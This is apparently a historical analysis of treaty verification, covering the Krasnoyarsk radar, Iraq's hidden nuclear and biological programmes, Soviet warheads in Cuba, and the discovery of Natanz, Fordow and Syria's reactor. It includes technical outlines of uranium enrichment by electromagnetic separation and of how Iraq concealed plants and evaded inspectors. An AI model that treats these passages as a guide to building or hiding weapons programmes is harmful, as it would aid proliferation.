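| Older satellite-tracking radars | Tracking satellites | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, used together | 1.5–2 m |
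| Two older radars near Moscow | Managing a missile defence | 25° | About 0.1 m |
| Pushkino | Guiding interceptors | 30° | About 0.01 m |

An older early-warning antenna with a tilt of 20 degrees could follow objects from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it, which suits a radar meant to detect missiles as they come over the horizon. To follow satellites across the whole sky, Soviet engineers had combined antennas with four different tilts, but Krasnoyarsk had only one.

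The Soviet explanation was partly true, though. Podvig writes that the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space, a secondary task that Soviet planners had assigned to the whole early-warning network in 1972. But it was the same type of radar as those at Pechora and Gabala, so he thinks it should have counted as an early-warning radar. This seems right, because if a secondary use were enough for the exemption, either country could have put an early-warning radar anywhere it liked.

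The Pentagon suspected that the radar had a more dangerous purpose: "battle management" for a missile defence, which means tracking incoming warheads and helping to direct interceptors towards them. The radar was near bases for long-range missiles, and its position inland would have given it some protection. About three quarters of the Soviet strategic arsenal was on land-based missiles, and the United States was about to deploy submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy many of them in their silos. In *Krasnoyarsk radar*, an April 1985 article in The Christian Science Monitor, the physicist Michael Lewis suggested that the radar might survive the start of an attack for long enough to help defend some of those land-based missiles. The Soviet Union could add the interceptors and smaller radars later, or offer to give up the radar in negotiations.

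The CIA was more doubtful. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported what two CIA officials told Congress. Lawrence Gershwin said the radar could feed tracking data to other radars, which would then direct interceptors, but that this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide defence. Robert Gates, who headed the agency's analysis, pointed out that the radar was a large fixed target and that nuclear explosions might interfere with its signals. He said analysts disagreed about how well such radars could manage a missile defence. The radar's long wavelength supports these doubts, since radars with shorter wavelengths generally track more precisely and suffer less interference from nuclear explosions.

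Early warning is the best explanation for the radar. The interpreters had reached that conclusion by January 1984, and the subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) describes the radar as closing the final gap in warning coverage. Gertz's article is less clear, since it says the secret American report both ruled out early warning and described the radar as filling a gap in that coverage. Better evidence comes from an internal note by Katayev (1986), a Soviet official, who admitted that the antenna faced inward, against the treaty's terms, to cover the north-eastern direction from which missiles might come.

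Soviet planners seem to have accepted a worse site that also broke a treaty because it saved money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), a blog post by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had a brutal climate and no infrastructure. After long internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site. The experts recalled that nobody had imagined how much political trouble it would cause. Their account may flatter the Soviet government, since saving money looks better than secretly planning a missile defence, but it fits the radar's design and Katayev's private note.

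### What the photographs could settle

Photographs showed where the radar stood, which way it faced and which other radars it resembled. By April 1987, people outside government could check some of this. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that *Jane's Defence Weekly* had published a picture from a commercial satellite company that appeared to support the American charge.

The pictures could not show what Soviet leaders intended to do with the radar. They also revealed little about the computers that would go inside it, which mattered because experts cited by Gertz thought the radar would need fast computers to coordinate a missile defence.

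The Americans could judge the radar illegal without knowing exactly what it was for. Both of the other suggested uses were illegal at that site, so they only needed to reject the Soviet claim that it was for space tracking, and its location, direction and design gave them strong grounds to do so. Even then, the Reagan administration at first called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and did not call it a definite one until February 1985, a year and a half after the discovery.

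Intent mattered much more in judging the danger. An early-warning radar in the wrong place did little to change the military balance, but the first part of a nationwide missile defence might have required the United States to build more or better missiles. In 1985 the Pentagon had not yet decided to ask for extra money for countermeasures such as decoys, according to the Los Angeles Times. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said Soviet violations had not so far harmed American security.

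### How much time was left

The radar was only about half built when the Americans found it. They had missed roughly the first two years of construction, but they estimated that the exterior would be finished in about three more years and the radar would be working in four or five.

Even a working radar would not have stopped any missiles by itself. In *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions*, Staples (1987) circulated a draft in which Adelman's agency estimated that the Soviets would need at least three to five years to build a new radar and two to five to build a launch site for interceptors. A nationwide defence would require much more construction, and the draft put the chance of such a deployment in the late 1980s or early 1990s at roughly 10 percent.

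Lewis argued in 1985 that the treaty had succeeded in one respect, because its drafters wrote it so that cheating would be visible long before it mattered militarily. The case supports him, but only because the treaty restricted something large, fixed and slow to build. If the radar had taken two years to build instead of six or more, the same gap in satellite coverage would have lasted until the radar was ready for use.

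Smaller radars were harder to follow. The 1987 draft mentions two, known in the West as Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, which the Soviet Union had moved from the Sary-Shagan test centre to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Belarus. The Americans did not know what the Soviet Union would do with the radars there, and they had no evidence that it was mass-producing or secretly deploying either type.

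## Iraq's nuclear programme: missed by inspectors and found after a war

During the 1980s, Iraq worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon while IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre twice a year. Satellites could photograph the programme's largest plants, but foreign governments do not seem to have understood what they were for. Inspectors identified their purpose only in the summer of 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

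### What the inspectors checked

The research centre was at Tuwaitha, just outside Baghdad. Thorne (1992) writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the facilities under inspection were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. They took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors did not search the other buildings because safeguards covered only declared material.

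In some of those buildings, Iraqi scientists were testing machines to enrich uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and weapon designers generally want at least 90 percent.

Iraq also evaded the checks on one of the inspected reactors. It secretly made fuel, irradiated it in the reactor and separated about three grams of plutonium from it. It separated a similar amount from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. A bomb needs several kilograms, so the work was useful mainly as practice.

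The IAEA had the authority to call for special inspections of undeclared sites. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) says that it had never done so, and that there was no record of any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requesting such an inspection in Iraq or supplying data to justify one. Davis and Kay had some reason to defend the agency, since both had inspected Iraq for it in 1991 and Kay had been on its staff. But they also criticised its directors' policy of not working with intelligence services. The directors would probably have turned down secret information about Iraq if a government had offered any.

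### Separating uranium with magnets

Iraq's main method of enrichment was electromagnetic isotope separation, which exploits the small difference in weight between the two kinds of uranium atom. Operators turn a uranium compound into vapour and give its atoms an electric charge. A high voltage accelerates the charged atoms into a beam inside a vacuum chamber, and a large magnet bends the beam. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve than the heavier atoms, so the two kinds land in separate collecting pockets.

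At a given voltage, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of the atom's mass, so the radii of the two parts of the beam differ by only about 0.6 percent. With a radius of 1.2 metres, as in Iraq's largest machines, the two parts would be about 1.5 centimetres apart after half a circle. The operators then have to stop the machine, open it and recover the uranium chemically. Iraq planned to enrich uranium to about 18 percent in large machines and then to 93 percent in smaller ones.

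American engineers had used this method during the Second World War to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. They gave it up once they had a more economical process, and the American government later published many of the details.

### Why outsiders did not expect it

By the 1980s, most experts thought electromagnetic separation was obsolete. It needs a great deal of electricity and labour, and it wastes much of the uranium. These drawbacks mattered less to Iraq, which had spare, cheap hydroelectric power and a government willing to pay almost any price for a bomb.

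Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating. Iraqi officials said the attack led them to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium and to work in much greater secrecy. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) describes the evaluation of enrichment methods that Iraq completed later in 1981. The Iraqis liked the electromagnetic method because information about it was public, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and Iraqi factories could make the prototypes. The machines also had no fast-moving parts, and one could break down without stopping the others.

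Iraq also ordered the iron for its magnets from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, and finished the pieces at home. A complete magnet was about 5.5 metres across and weighed more than 50 tons. At the main plant, builders buried the power lines to conceal how much electricity it used. The plant had no rows of fences or air defences to mark it out, although the surrounding area was closed to civilians.

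Davis and Kay called the failure to consider this method a major intelligence error. Independent experts had made the same error, and some still found it hard to believe that Iraq had used the method after inspectors began to uncover the evidence. Davis and Kay added that outsiders had underestimated how much modern computers could improve the old machines. That view was reasonable in 1992, but Albright later found from Iraqi records that the machines often broke down.

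### Plants, people and money

In April 1987, Iraq hired a Yugoslav company to construct the buildings for its main enrichment plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. Iraq planned to install 90 separation machines there, but only eight were in place when the war began in January 1991. Iraqi builders were building a copy of the plant at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometres north-west of Baghdad, and had finished 80 to 90 percent of the construction. If an enemy found and destroyed one plant, the other might survive.

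A separate group worked on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. It started in 1987 at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and made little progress until German experts began supplying secret designs in 1988. By 1990 the group was running a test machine at Rashdiya and building a centrifuge factory at Al Furat, south of the city. Its declared aim was a plant of 1,000 centrifuges that could make 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. Such a plant is much easier to hide than Tarmiya because the machines are small.

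In August 1988, Iraq began building a site at Al Atheer to design and assemble the bomb. Iraqi designers had chosen an implosion weapon, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction can start.

Davis and Kay estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 were worth perhaps $5–10 billion. These were early figures, and the staff numbers came from Kay's evidence to the US Senate in October 1991. Later accounts are more cautious. Albright put the cost of the enrichment work at more than $1 billion. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a report by the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion of 2003, counted several thousand personnel at the end of the programme. Some of the difference may depend on whether the counts include builders and factory workers.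 Even by the lower figures, outsiders missed a very large project.

### How close Iraq was to a bomb

In 1988, Iraq planned to have its first nuclear weapon by the summer of 1991. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) reported that later estimates of how much longer Iraq would have needed at the time of the war ranged from months to three or four years. The range is so wide partly because Iraq could have taken uranium from its own enrichment plants or from the fuel in its research reactors.

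Iraq's own plants were the slower source of material for a bomb. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough, which means between mid-1992 and mid-1993 if counted from January 1991. Albright's earliest dates for the first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium were similar. It might have been ready in 1992 if Iraq had fed the machines with slightly enriched uranium, or in mid-1993 if it had used natural uranium. But he thought the true dates would probably have been at least a year or two later.

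It seems more likely that Iraq would have made its first bomb with uranium from its enrichment machines in 1994 or 1995 than in 1992. Inspectors made their first estimates in the summer of 1991, when the head of the programme, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was giving them the impression that his staff had solved most of the problems. The inspectors also misunderstood an Iraqi figure for how much of the time the machines were working. But monthly progress reports that they seized in September showed that the eight machines at Tarmiya produced only about 150 grams of uranium enriched to roughly 4 percent in November 1990, the machines' best month. Albright calculated that this was about 5 percent of their designed output. By the end of the programme, the machines at Tarmiya and Tuwaitha had made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, and only about 7 grams of it was above 20 percent.

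The bomb itself was also unfinished. According to a summary of the IAEA's findings published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, Iraq had made major progress on the design but still faced significant hurdles. The design nearing completion was about 120 centimetres across, too wide for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, which needed a warhead of 70 to 80 centimetres. Iraq did not expect to finish a larger missile until 1993.

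### The crash plan of August 1990

Iraq also had about 39 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in French and Soviet reactor fuel, all of it under safeguards. Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders decided to use this fuel for a weapon. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the programme, ordered that a bomb be ready within six months.

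Iraqi engineers planned to dissolve the fuel and extract the uranium, enrich some of it further in about 50 centrifuges, turn it into metal and shape it into a core. The extraction equipment at Tuwaitha was ready by mid-January 1991, and workers had cut the ends off one fuel element to prepare it. Then coalition aircraft destroyed the building. The centrifuges were much further behind because an international embargo had cut off parts. The designers had considered using the uranium without enriching it further, which would have avoided this delay but made the bomb harder to design.

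Albright reported that Iraq might have completed a nuclear explosive by the middle or end of 1991 if it had not been bombed and had solved its remaining technical problems. Albright and Hamza (1998), in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, gave a similar range, from a few months to a year after January 1991. Khidhir Hamza had been a senior official in the programme, so he knew it well but also stood to gain if it seemed important. The Iraq Survey Group was more sceptical and listed unsolved problems at every stage, from recovering the uranium to designing the weapon. Iraq probably had enough uranium for only one bomb, since it expected to lose much of it in processing.

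Iraq timed its planned diversion to fall between inspections. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports an Iraqi admission that the diversion was to begin after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990. With two inspections a year, the next would have been due in about May 1991. Under Kamel's original timetable, the bomb would have been finished before then, but the work was several months late.

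If there had been no war, the May inspection would probably have exposed the plan. The engineers meant to process one fuel element a day, starting with the unused and lightly used fuel because it was the least radioactive. If they had started in mid-January and kept to that rate, they would have finished all 107 of those elements by early May. Inspectors would have found more than 100 fuel elements missing, along with about 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iraq might have tried to deceive the inspectors with dummy elements or refused to let them in, but a refusal would itself have been a warning.

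Such a warning would have come very late. If Iraq could have finished the bomb by the middle of 1991, other governments would have had a few weeks to respond, or about seven months if it had needed until the end of the year. When the warning came, the uranium would already have been out of the fuel and easy to hide. Safeguards on declared material would have revealed the theft, but they might not have left enough time to reverse it.

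Outsiders did not expect an Iraqi bomb so soon. The London Review of Books (1991) quotes a November 1990 Library of Congress brief in which Warren Donnelly wrote that Iraq would probably be unable to make nuclear explosives for many years. The crash plan remained secret until 1995.

### How the programme came to light

During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced the Americans the building was important. They destroyed the site in heavy raids, along with Ash Sharqat, where they had spotted identical buildings, but they still did not know what either plant was for.

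In April 1991, Iraq accepted ceasefire terms that required it to declare its nuclear weapons work and let inspectors examine it. Instead, it tried to hide the whole programme, as it did with its biological weapons. Iraq omitted Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and both centrifuge sites from its first declarations. Workers stripped equipment from the buildings, buried some of it and spread rubble to disguise what the buildings had been used for.

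The first inspection team arrived in May. Iraqi officials said that Tarmiya had made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed how much power the site had needed. More than 100 one-megawatt transformers had fed a single hall. The team could rule out centrifuges and missiles but could not yet prove what had been there.

While the team was in Iraq, a man defected and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. American specialists who had worked on the wartime machines studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya and began to understand the layout of the buildings. Reconnaissance pictures also showed Iraqi crews digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had gone. The discs turned out to be parts of the magnets.

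A second team tried to find them. On 23 June, guards kept the team out of a military site where it had photographed boxed equipment through the fence. When the guards let the team in three days later, the site was empty. On 28 June, the inspectors arrived without notice at another military compound, near Fallujah. Guards there also refused to let them in, but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove round the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the equipment while Iraqi security men fired shots. The inspectors kept the film.

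On 7 July, under threat of further action by the Security Council, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It continued to deny that it had tried to design a weapon.

In September, acting on intelligence, inspectors searched two buildings in central Baghdad and found reports on implosion calculations, explosives and the device that would start the chain reaction. Iraqi forces took back most of the first day's papers for about six hours, and officials later said they had removed those on weapon design. Starting the next day, Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of extracts from the agency's reports, says the inspectors still kept enough papers to prove the real purpose of Al Atheer.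 Iraq admitted that purpose on 21 October.

Inspectors still had not uncovered the whole programme. They made only a cursory visit to Rashdiya in the summer of 1991, and Iraq kept denying the site's importance after defectors had identified it. After Hussein Kamel himself defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents and admitted both the real role of Rashdiya and the crash plan. The crash plan was Iraq's quickest route to a bomb, and inspectors had not known about it for four years, despite their formal right to go anywhere.

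### Was this a second chance?

Iraq had no nuclear weapon to deploy, so there was no second chance to detect the programme at deployment. Dillon (2002), in *L'AIEA en Iraq*, repeats the IAEA's conclusion that nothing indicated Iraq had succeeded in making one. The inspectors found factories, laboratories and documents from the production stage after the war had interrupted the work.

Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, Tarmiya was large, took years to build and stood where satellites could photograph it. But while American analysts could compare the radar with a recent example, they had no recent example of an electromagnetic plant to compare with Tarmiya.

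The war also makes Iraq a poor guide to how often states will discover such programmes. Iraq's defeat after it invaded Kuwait allowed the Security Council to impose inspections that no government would normally accept. States cannot count on other violators starting and losing a war before their weapons are ready.

According to the Washington Institute report, Iraq would probably have had a small nuclear arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had stayed out of Kuwait. It is hard to say whether anyone would have noticed in time. Iraq wanted to put the weapons on missiles, and a missile with a nuclear warhead can look much like one with an ordinary warhead. A test explosion would have been easier to detect, but Jafar told inspectors that Iraq did not intend to carry one out until it had several weapons. The first unmistakable sign might therefore have been a test carried out when Iraq could already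 use nuclear weapons.

### Signs that governments may have missed

*The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) traces the warnings back to 1979. Andre Gsponer was then a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. A colleague told him that an Iraqi engineer had been asking how CERN had built an unusual large magnet. The engineer said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, and CERN's magnet was not superconducting. He also said that Jafar, who had worked at CERN in the 1970s, had sent him. Gsponer concluded that Iraq probably wanted to enrich uranium with magnets.

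CERN's leaders rejected the story when a Geneva newspaper published it in 1995. The director general, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, replied that Iraq had eventually chosen a different magnet design and that the engineer had received only public information. The physicist Jack Steinberger said the magnet could not have been of interest for separating uranium. Steinberger's objection is more serious, but an engineer comparing designs might well ask about one that he later rejects. Hamza later said that Iraq had collected magnet design software from CERN in the 1970s, which supports Gsponer's account, and Gsponer was probably right about what interested Iraq.

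But his warning never reached the governments that might have acted on it. He mentioned Iraq's interest in large magnets in a draft paper for a 1980 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but removed that chapter before sending the paper to the delegations because he was afraid of endangering himself and his former colleagues. The newspaper article says that his conference paper named Iraq, but Gsponer's own more detailed account contradicts this. The visit took place eight years before Iraq ordered the buildings at Tarmiya, so it could have suggested which method to look for but not where.

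Iraq's purchases in the late 1980s were a stronger sign. Erkman and colleagues quote Jon Jennekens, a former head of IAEA safeguards, complaining that the United States and Britain had caught people trying to supply Iraq with high-precision timing devices but had not told the agency. They also quote a 1993 article in which Albright argued that intelligence agencies knew enough before the invasion of Kuwait to justify some kind of intervention, but that Western governments had not pursued the leads aggressively. Davis and Kay suggest this was partly because the United States had favoured Iraq in its war with Iran. The IAEA has since argued that, with wider powers and better use of published information, it would have learned more about Iraq's intentions before 1990. That is plausible, although the important clues are much easier to pick out afterwards.

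Erkman and colleagues go further and suggest that Western intelligence agencies knew about the electromagnetic programme all along and used the inspections to hide that they knew. They doubt that such a large project could have escaped notice, and point out that President George H. W. Bush warned before the war that Iraq might be months from a bomb. But Bush did not need secret knowledge of Tarmiya to say so, because the IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's stock of highly enriched uranium for years.

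The bombing is better evidence of what the agencies knew. If American planners had understood Tarmiya's importance, they probably would not have left the bombing of its main building to an aircraft diverted from another target. They knew that Iraq was working on centrifuges, but they did not find or bomb Rashdiya, where most of that work took place.

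## Cases that went otherwise: weapons unseen after deployment and programmes caught before it

Iraq had no nuclear weapon in 1991, but it did deploy biological weapons, and no outsider found them. Shortly before the war, Iraqi forces moved 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with bacteria or toxins to four sites and kept them there until the fighting ended. The American-led coalition feared such weapons enough to vaccinate many of its troops against anthrax. But United Nations inspectors did not learn that Iraq had filled and deployed these bombs and warheads until August 1995, about four years after Iraq says it destroyed them.

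### Iraq's biological bombs and warheads

Iraq's main biological weapons plant was at Al Hakam, south-west of Baghdad. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), workers there began making botulinum toxin, which paralyses muscles, in April 1989 and anthrax bacteria a month later. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also took over a plant that made foot-and-mouth vaccine and used it to produce more toxin.

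Technicians began filling weapons on a large scale in December 1990. They put botulinum toxin in 100 bombs, anthrax in 50, and aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer, in 16. They also filled warheads for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, 13 with botulinum toxin, ten with anthrax and two with aflatoxin.

Iraq had the weapons at their wartime sites about a month after it began filling them. A government that waited for finished weapons would have had almost no warning, and it probably would not have recognised them. Iraq had earlier told inspectors that the same bombs and warheads were chemical weapons.

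Iraq supplied all these figures, and they changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities* lists seven aflatoxin bombs instead of 16. The Washington Institute also lists 25 warheads, but only five with anthrax. Inspectors could not check the figures by counting the weapons, because Iraq said it had destroyed them in mid-1991 on a spoken order that no official could date. A later United Nations report said inspectors still could not verify that Iraq's account of the programme was complete.

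### Seventeen missing tons

The inspectors worked for the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council set up in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. For four years, Iraq told them that its military biology had consisted of a small research programme with ten staff.

In 1988, an Iraqi government import agency bought nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but neither the quantity nor the packaging fit that explanation. According to a United Nations report of April 1995, Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for four or five years. The medium also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally buy packets of a kilogram or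 less because an opened package soon spoils.

The inspectors could account for only about 22 tons. Iraq claimed it had sent the other 17 tons to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. Iraq produced delivery documents but later had to admit that officials had "recreated" them.

Al Hakam looked suspicious too. Iraq said it was an animal feed factory, but its animal house had an elaborate air filtration system, which would be useful for experiments with infectious agents but hardly for making feed. No foreign contractor had visited the site. When Iraq bought a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, it lied to the seller about where the machine was going.

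By April 1995, the commission had 16 cameras at Al Hakam, and U-2 aircraft had flown 243 missions over Iraq for it. These could help stop Iraq from starting again, but they could not show what workers had brewed at Al Hakam in 1990. The evidence of that earlier work came mostly from arithmetic and the building's design.

Iraq admitted to its biological weapons programme in two steps. On 1 July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them in weapons, and it repeated the denial in a written declaration on 4 August. Three days later Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's secret weapons programmes, left for Jordan. On 17 August Iraq told the commission's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, about the bombs and warheads, although Ekéus had not yet met Kamel. Iraq seems to have confessed because it expected Kamel to talk.

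The missing growth medium therefore helped expose the production of biological agents, and the defection exposed the deployed weapons. Accounting was only part of the reason the production was exposed, because Iraq also badly wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions and had offered to discuss biology if that looked likely. But without the 17 missing tons, the commission would have had a much weaker reason to keep asking.

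### What the U-2 did not find in Cuba

American aircraft found the Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962 but not the nuclear warheads, even though they photographed the bunkers that held them. The freighter *Indigirka* had brought the first warheads to Mariel on 4 October, ten days before the flight over San Cristóbal. It carried 36 one-megaton warheads for the medium-range missiles and 54 smaller ones for short-range weapons. The journalist Michael Dobbs traced the warheads by interviewing Soviet veterans and examining the original American film, and the National Security Archive (2008), a research institute in Washington, published his evidence.

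Soviet troops stored the large warheads in a bunker at Bejucal, near Havana. On 16 October the CIA told Kennedy that Bejucal was the "best candidate" for a nuclear store. The agency's analysts then lost interest because the site had only one fence, and by 22 October they were concentrating on another site, nearer Mariel, with double fences and guard tents. Low-flying aircraft photographed vans for carrying warheads at Bejucal on 23, 25 and 26 October, but nobody recognised them.

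The analysts made the same mistake at Managua, a few miles away, where a second bunker held warheads for short-range rockets. They had assumed that the Soviet army would guard nuclear warheads conspicuously. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* quotes their report of 27 October, which noted that vines had grown on parts of the fence.

In January 1963, the CIA established that another freighter, the *Aleksandrovsk*, had carried warheads to Cuba. It had sailed from a nuclear depot in the Soviet Arctic with special vans on its deck. An American warship had challenged the freighter on its way home the previous November, and the United States had apologised, not suspecting what was on board.

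Dobbs's evidence also changes the estimate of how much warning the Americans had. The CIA study estimated that crews could have launched some missiles by 14 October, assuming they had warheads. The warheads were in Cuba by then, but in the bunker at Bejucal. The consignment that Dobbs traced left for missile sites in central Cuba only on the night of 26 October and arrived around noon the next day. So the first missiles were probably further from a nuclear launch than the study implied, but only by some hours.

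The short-range nuclear weapons stayed secret for much longer. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) record 98 of them: 80 warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and six bombs for aircraft. American analysts mistook the cruise missiles for coastal defence missiles with ordinary explosives. They spotted Luna launchers on 25 October and knew these could fire nuclear warheads, but military planners discounted the possibility that any were in Cuba.

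This mistake was dangerous. On 2 November, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy in a memorandum that the plans for invading Cuba were "adequate and feasible" if nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons (National Security Archive, *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Soviet commanders on the island could physically have fired these weapons without codes from Moscow, though historians disagree about whether they had permission.

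The last of the warheads left Cuba on 1 December 1962, on a ship whose cargo American intelligence knew nothing about. Former American officials first learned of the short-range warheads in January 1992, when General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, revealed their presence at a conference in Havana. Information about the larger warheads also emerged gradually. Salinger (1989), Kennedy's former press secretary, wrote in *Gaps in the Cuban Missile Crisis Story* that a conference in Moscow had confirmed the arrival of 20 warheads. That count was still too low, because the *Indigirka* had delivered 36 and the *Aleksandrovsk* had brought another 24 for the longer-range missiles, though those 24 warheads were never unloaded.

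The Americans also underestimated the number of Soviet troops. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis* lists the official estimates, which Raymond Garthoff published in 1988. They rose from 4,500 on 3 October to between 8,000 and 10,000 by 22 October, and to between 12,000 and 16,000 by 19 November. In early 1963, after the crisis, analysts settled on 22,000. The true figure was about 42,000. Fidel Castro had said 40,000 some years after the crisis, and Soviet sources confirmed the full number to Garthoff.

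### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret at home. Around the time President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, the Soviet government decided to build a large new one based on recent advances in biotechnology, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. It ran the programme for nearly two decades in violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and a network of nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, some for the health and agriculture ministries and others for a supposed pharmaceutical enterprise called Biopreparat. A 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk made American officials suspicious,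 but outsiders grasped the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

### Programmes found before there was a weapon

Foreign governments and exiles have also exposed nuclear programmes while a state was still building the plants to make bomb material. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz, which turned out to be a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. Some accounts say a foreign intelligence service had given the group its information. Iran replied that it did not yet have to report the plant, because its agreement with the IAEA required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

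Western intelligence agencies found Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, while Iran was still building it inside a mountain near Qom. The American, British and French leaders made it public in September 2009, before it was operating and a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. American officials thought Iran had disclosed the plant because it realised they knew about it.

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in Syria. The following April, American officials said it had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, and released photographs taken inside it during construction. The photographs mattered because the Syrians had disguised the building, which looked like a plain box from above. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

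Routine inspections found none of these three sites, and Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding such sites. North Korea is a partial exception. When inspectors first checked its declaration in the early 1990s, they found that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted, but they were checking declared material, not searching for secret sites.

All these states were caught partly because making bomb material takes a large plant and years of building, which leaves time for someone to reveal the programme. Iraq, by contrast, began production at Al Hakam about a year after choosing the site, and it made its biological agents with equipment that breweries and vaccine factories also use.

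### How good is the record?

Baker reviewed how often nuclear verification had missed violations and found that the strongest widely used system in each of three areas had no known major failure. For states without nuclear weapons, this was IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to many more places. For the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, it was the inspections and data exchanges under the INF Treaty, START and New START. For nuclear tests, it was the worldwide network of sensors that monitors for them. But the older IAEA safeguards missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

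The good record is based on very few tests. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that seems to have pursued a nuclear weapon while an Additional Protocol applied to it. Inspectors discovered that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work, but it is unclear how long afterwards. In the treaties between the two big nuclear powers, Baker counts one allegation of a serious secret violation, a banned Russian missile that the United States complained about 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect. A system with only an even chance of catching a violation would still have a perfect record half the time after one attempt.

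The sensor network has done better, detecting all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. North Korea announced them, so there is independent evidence of how many there were. But a network with a 60 percent chance of detecting each test would still detect all six about one time in 20.

The small number of attempts may be good news, since governments may not cheat if they expect to be caught. But Baker's claim that no state has tried to divert a significant amount of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards is too generous. Iraq was preparing to do so in January 1991, when coalition bombing stopped it.

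Baker acknowledges a deeper difficulty, which is that a list of known violations omits any that were never exposed. If outsiders know of ten secret programmes and caught eight of them in time, the success rate appears to be 80 percent. If there were another ten that nobody has discovered, the true rate would be 40 percent.

Baker gives two reasons to think there are few such secrets. States usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, which they get only if others know about the weapons, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is fairly convincing for a finished nuclear arsenal, but much less so for biological weapons, which both Iraq and the Soviet Union denied having, or for a programme that a state abandons halfway.

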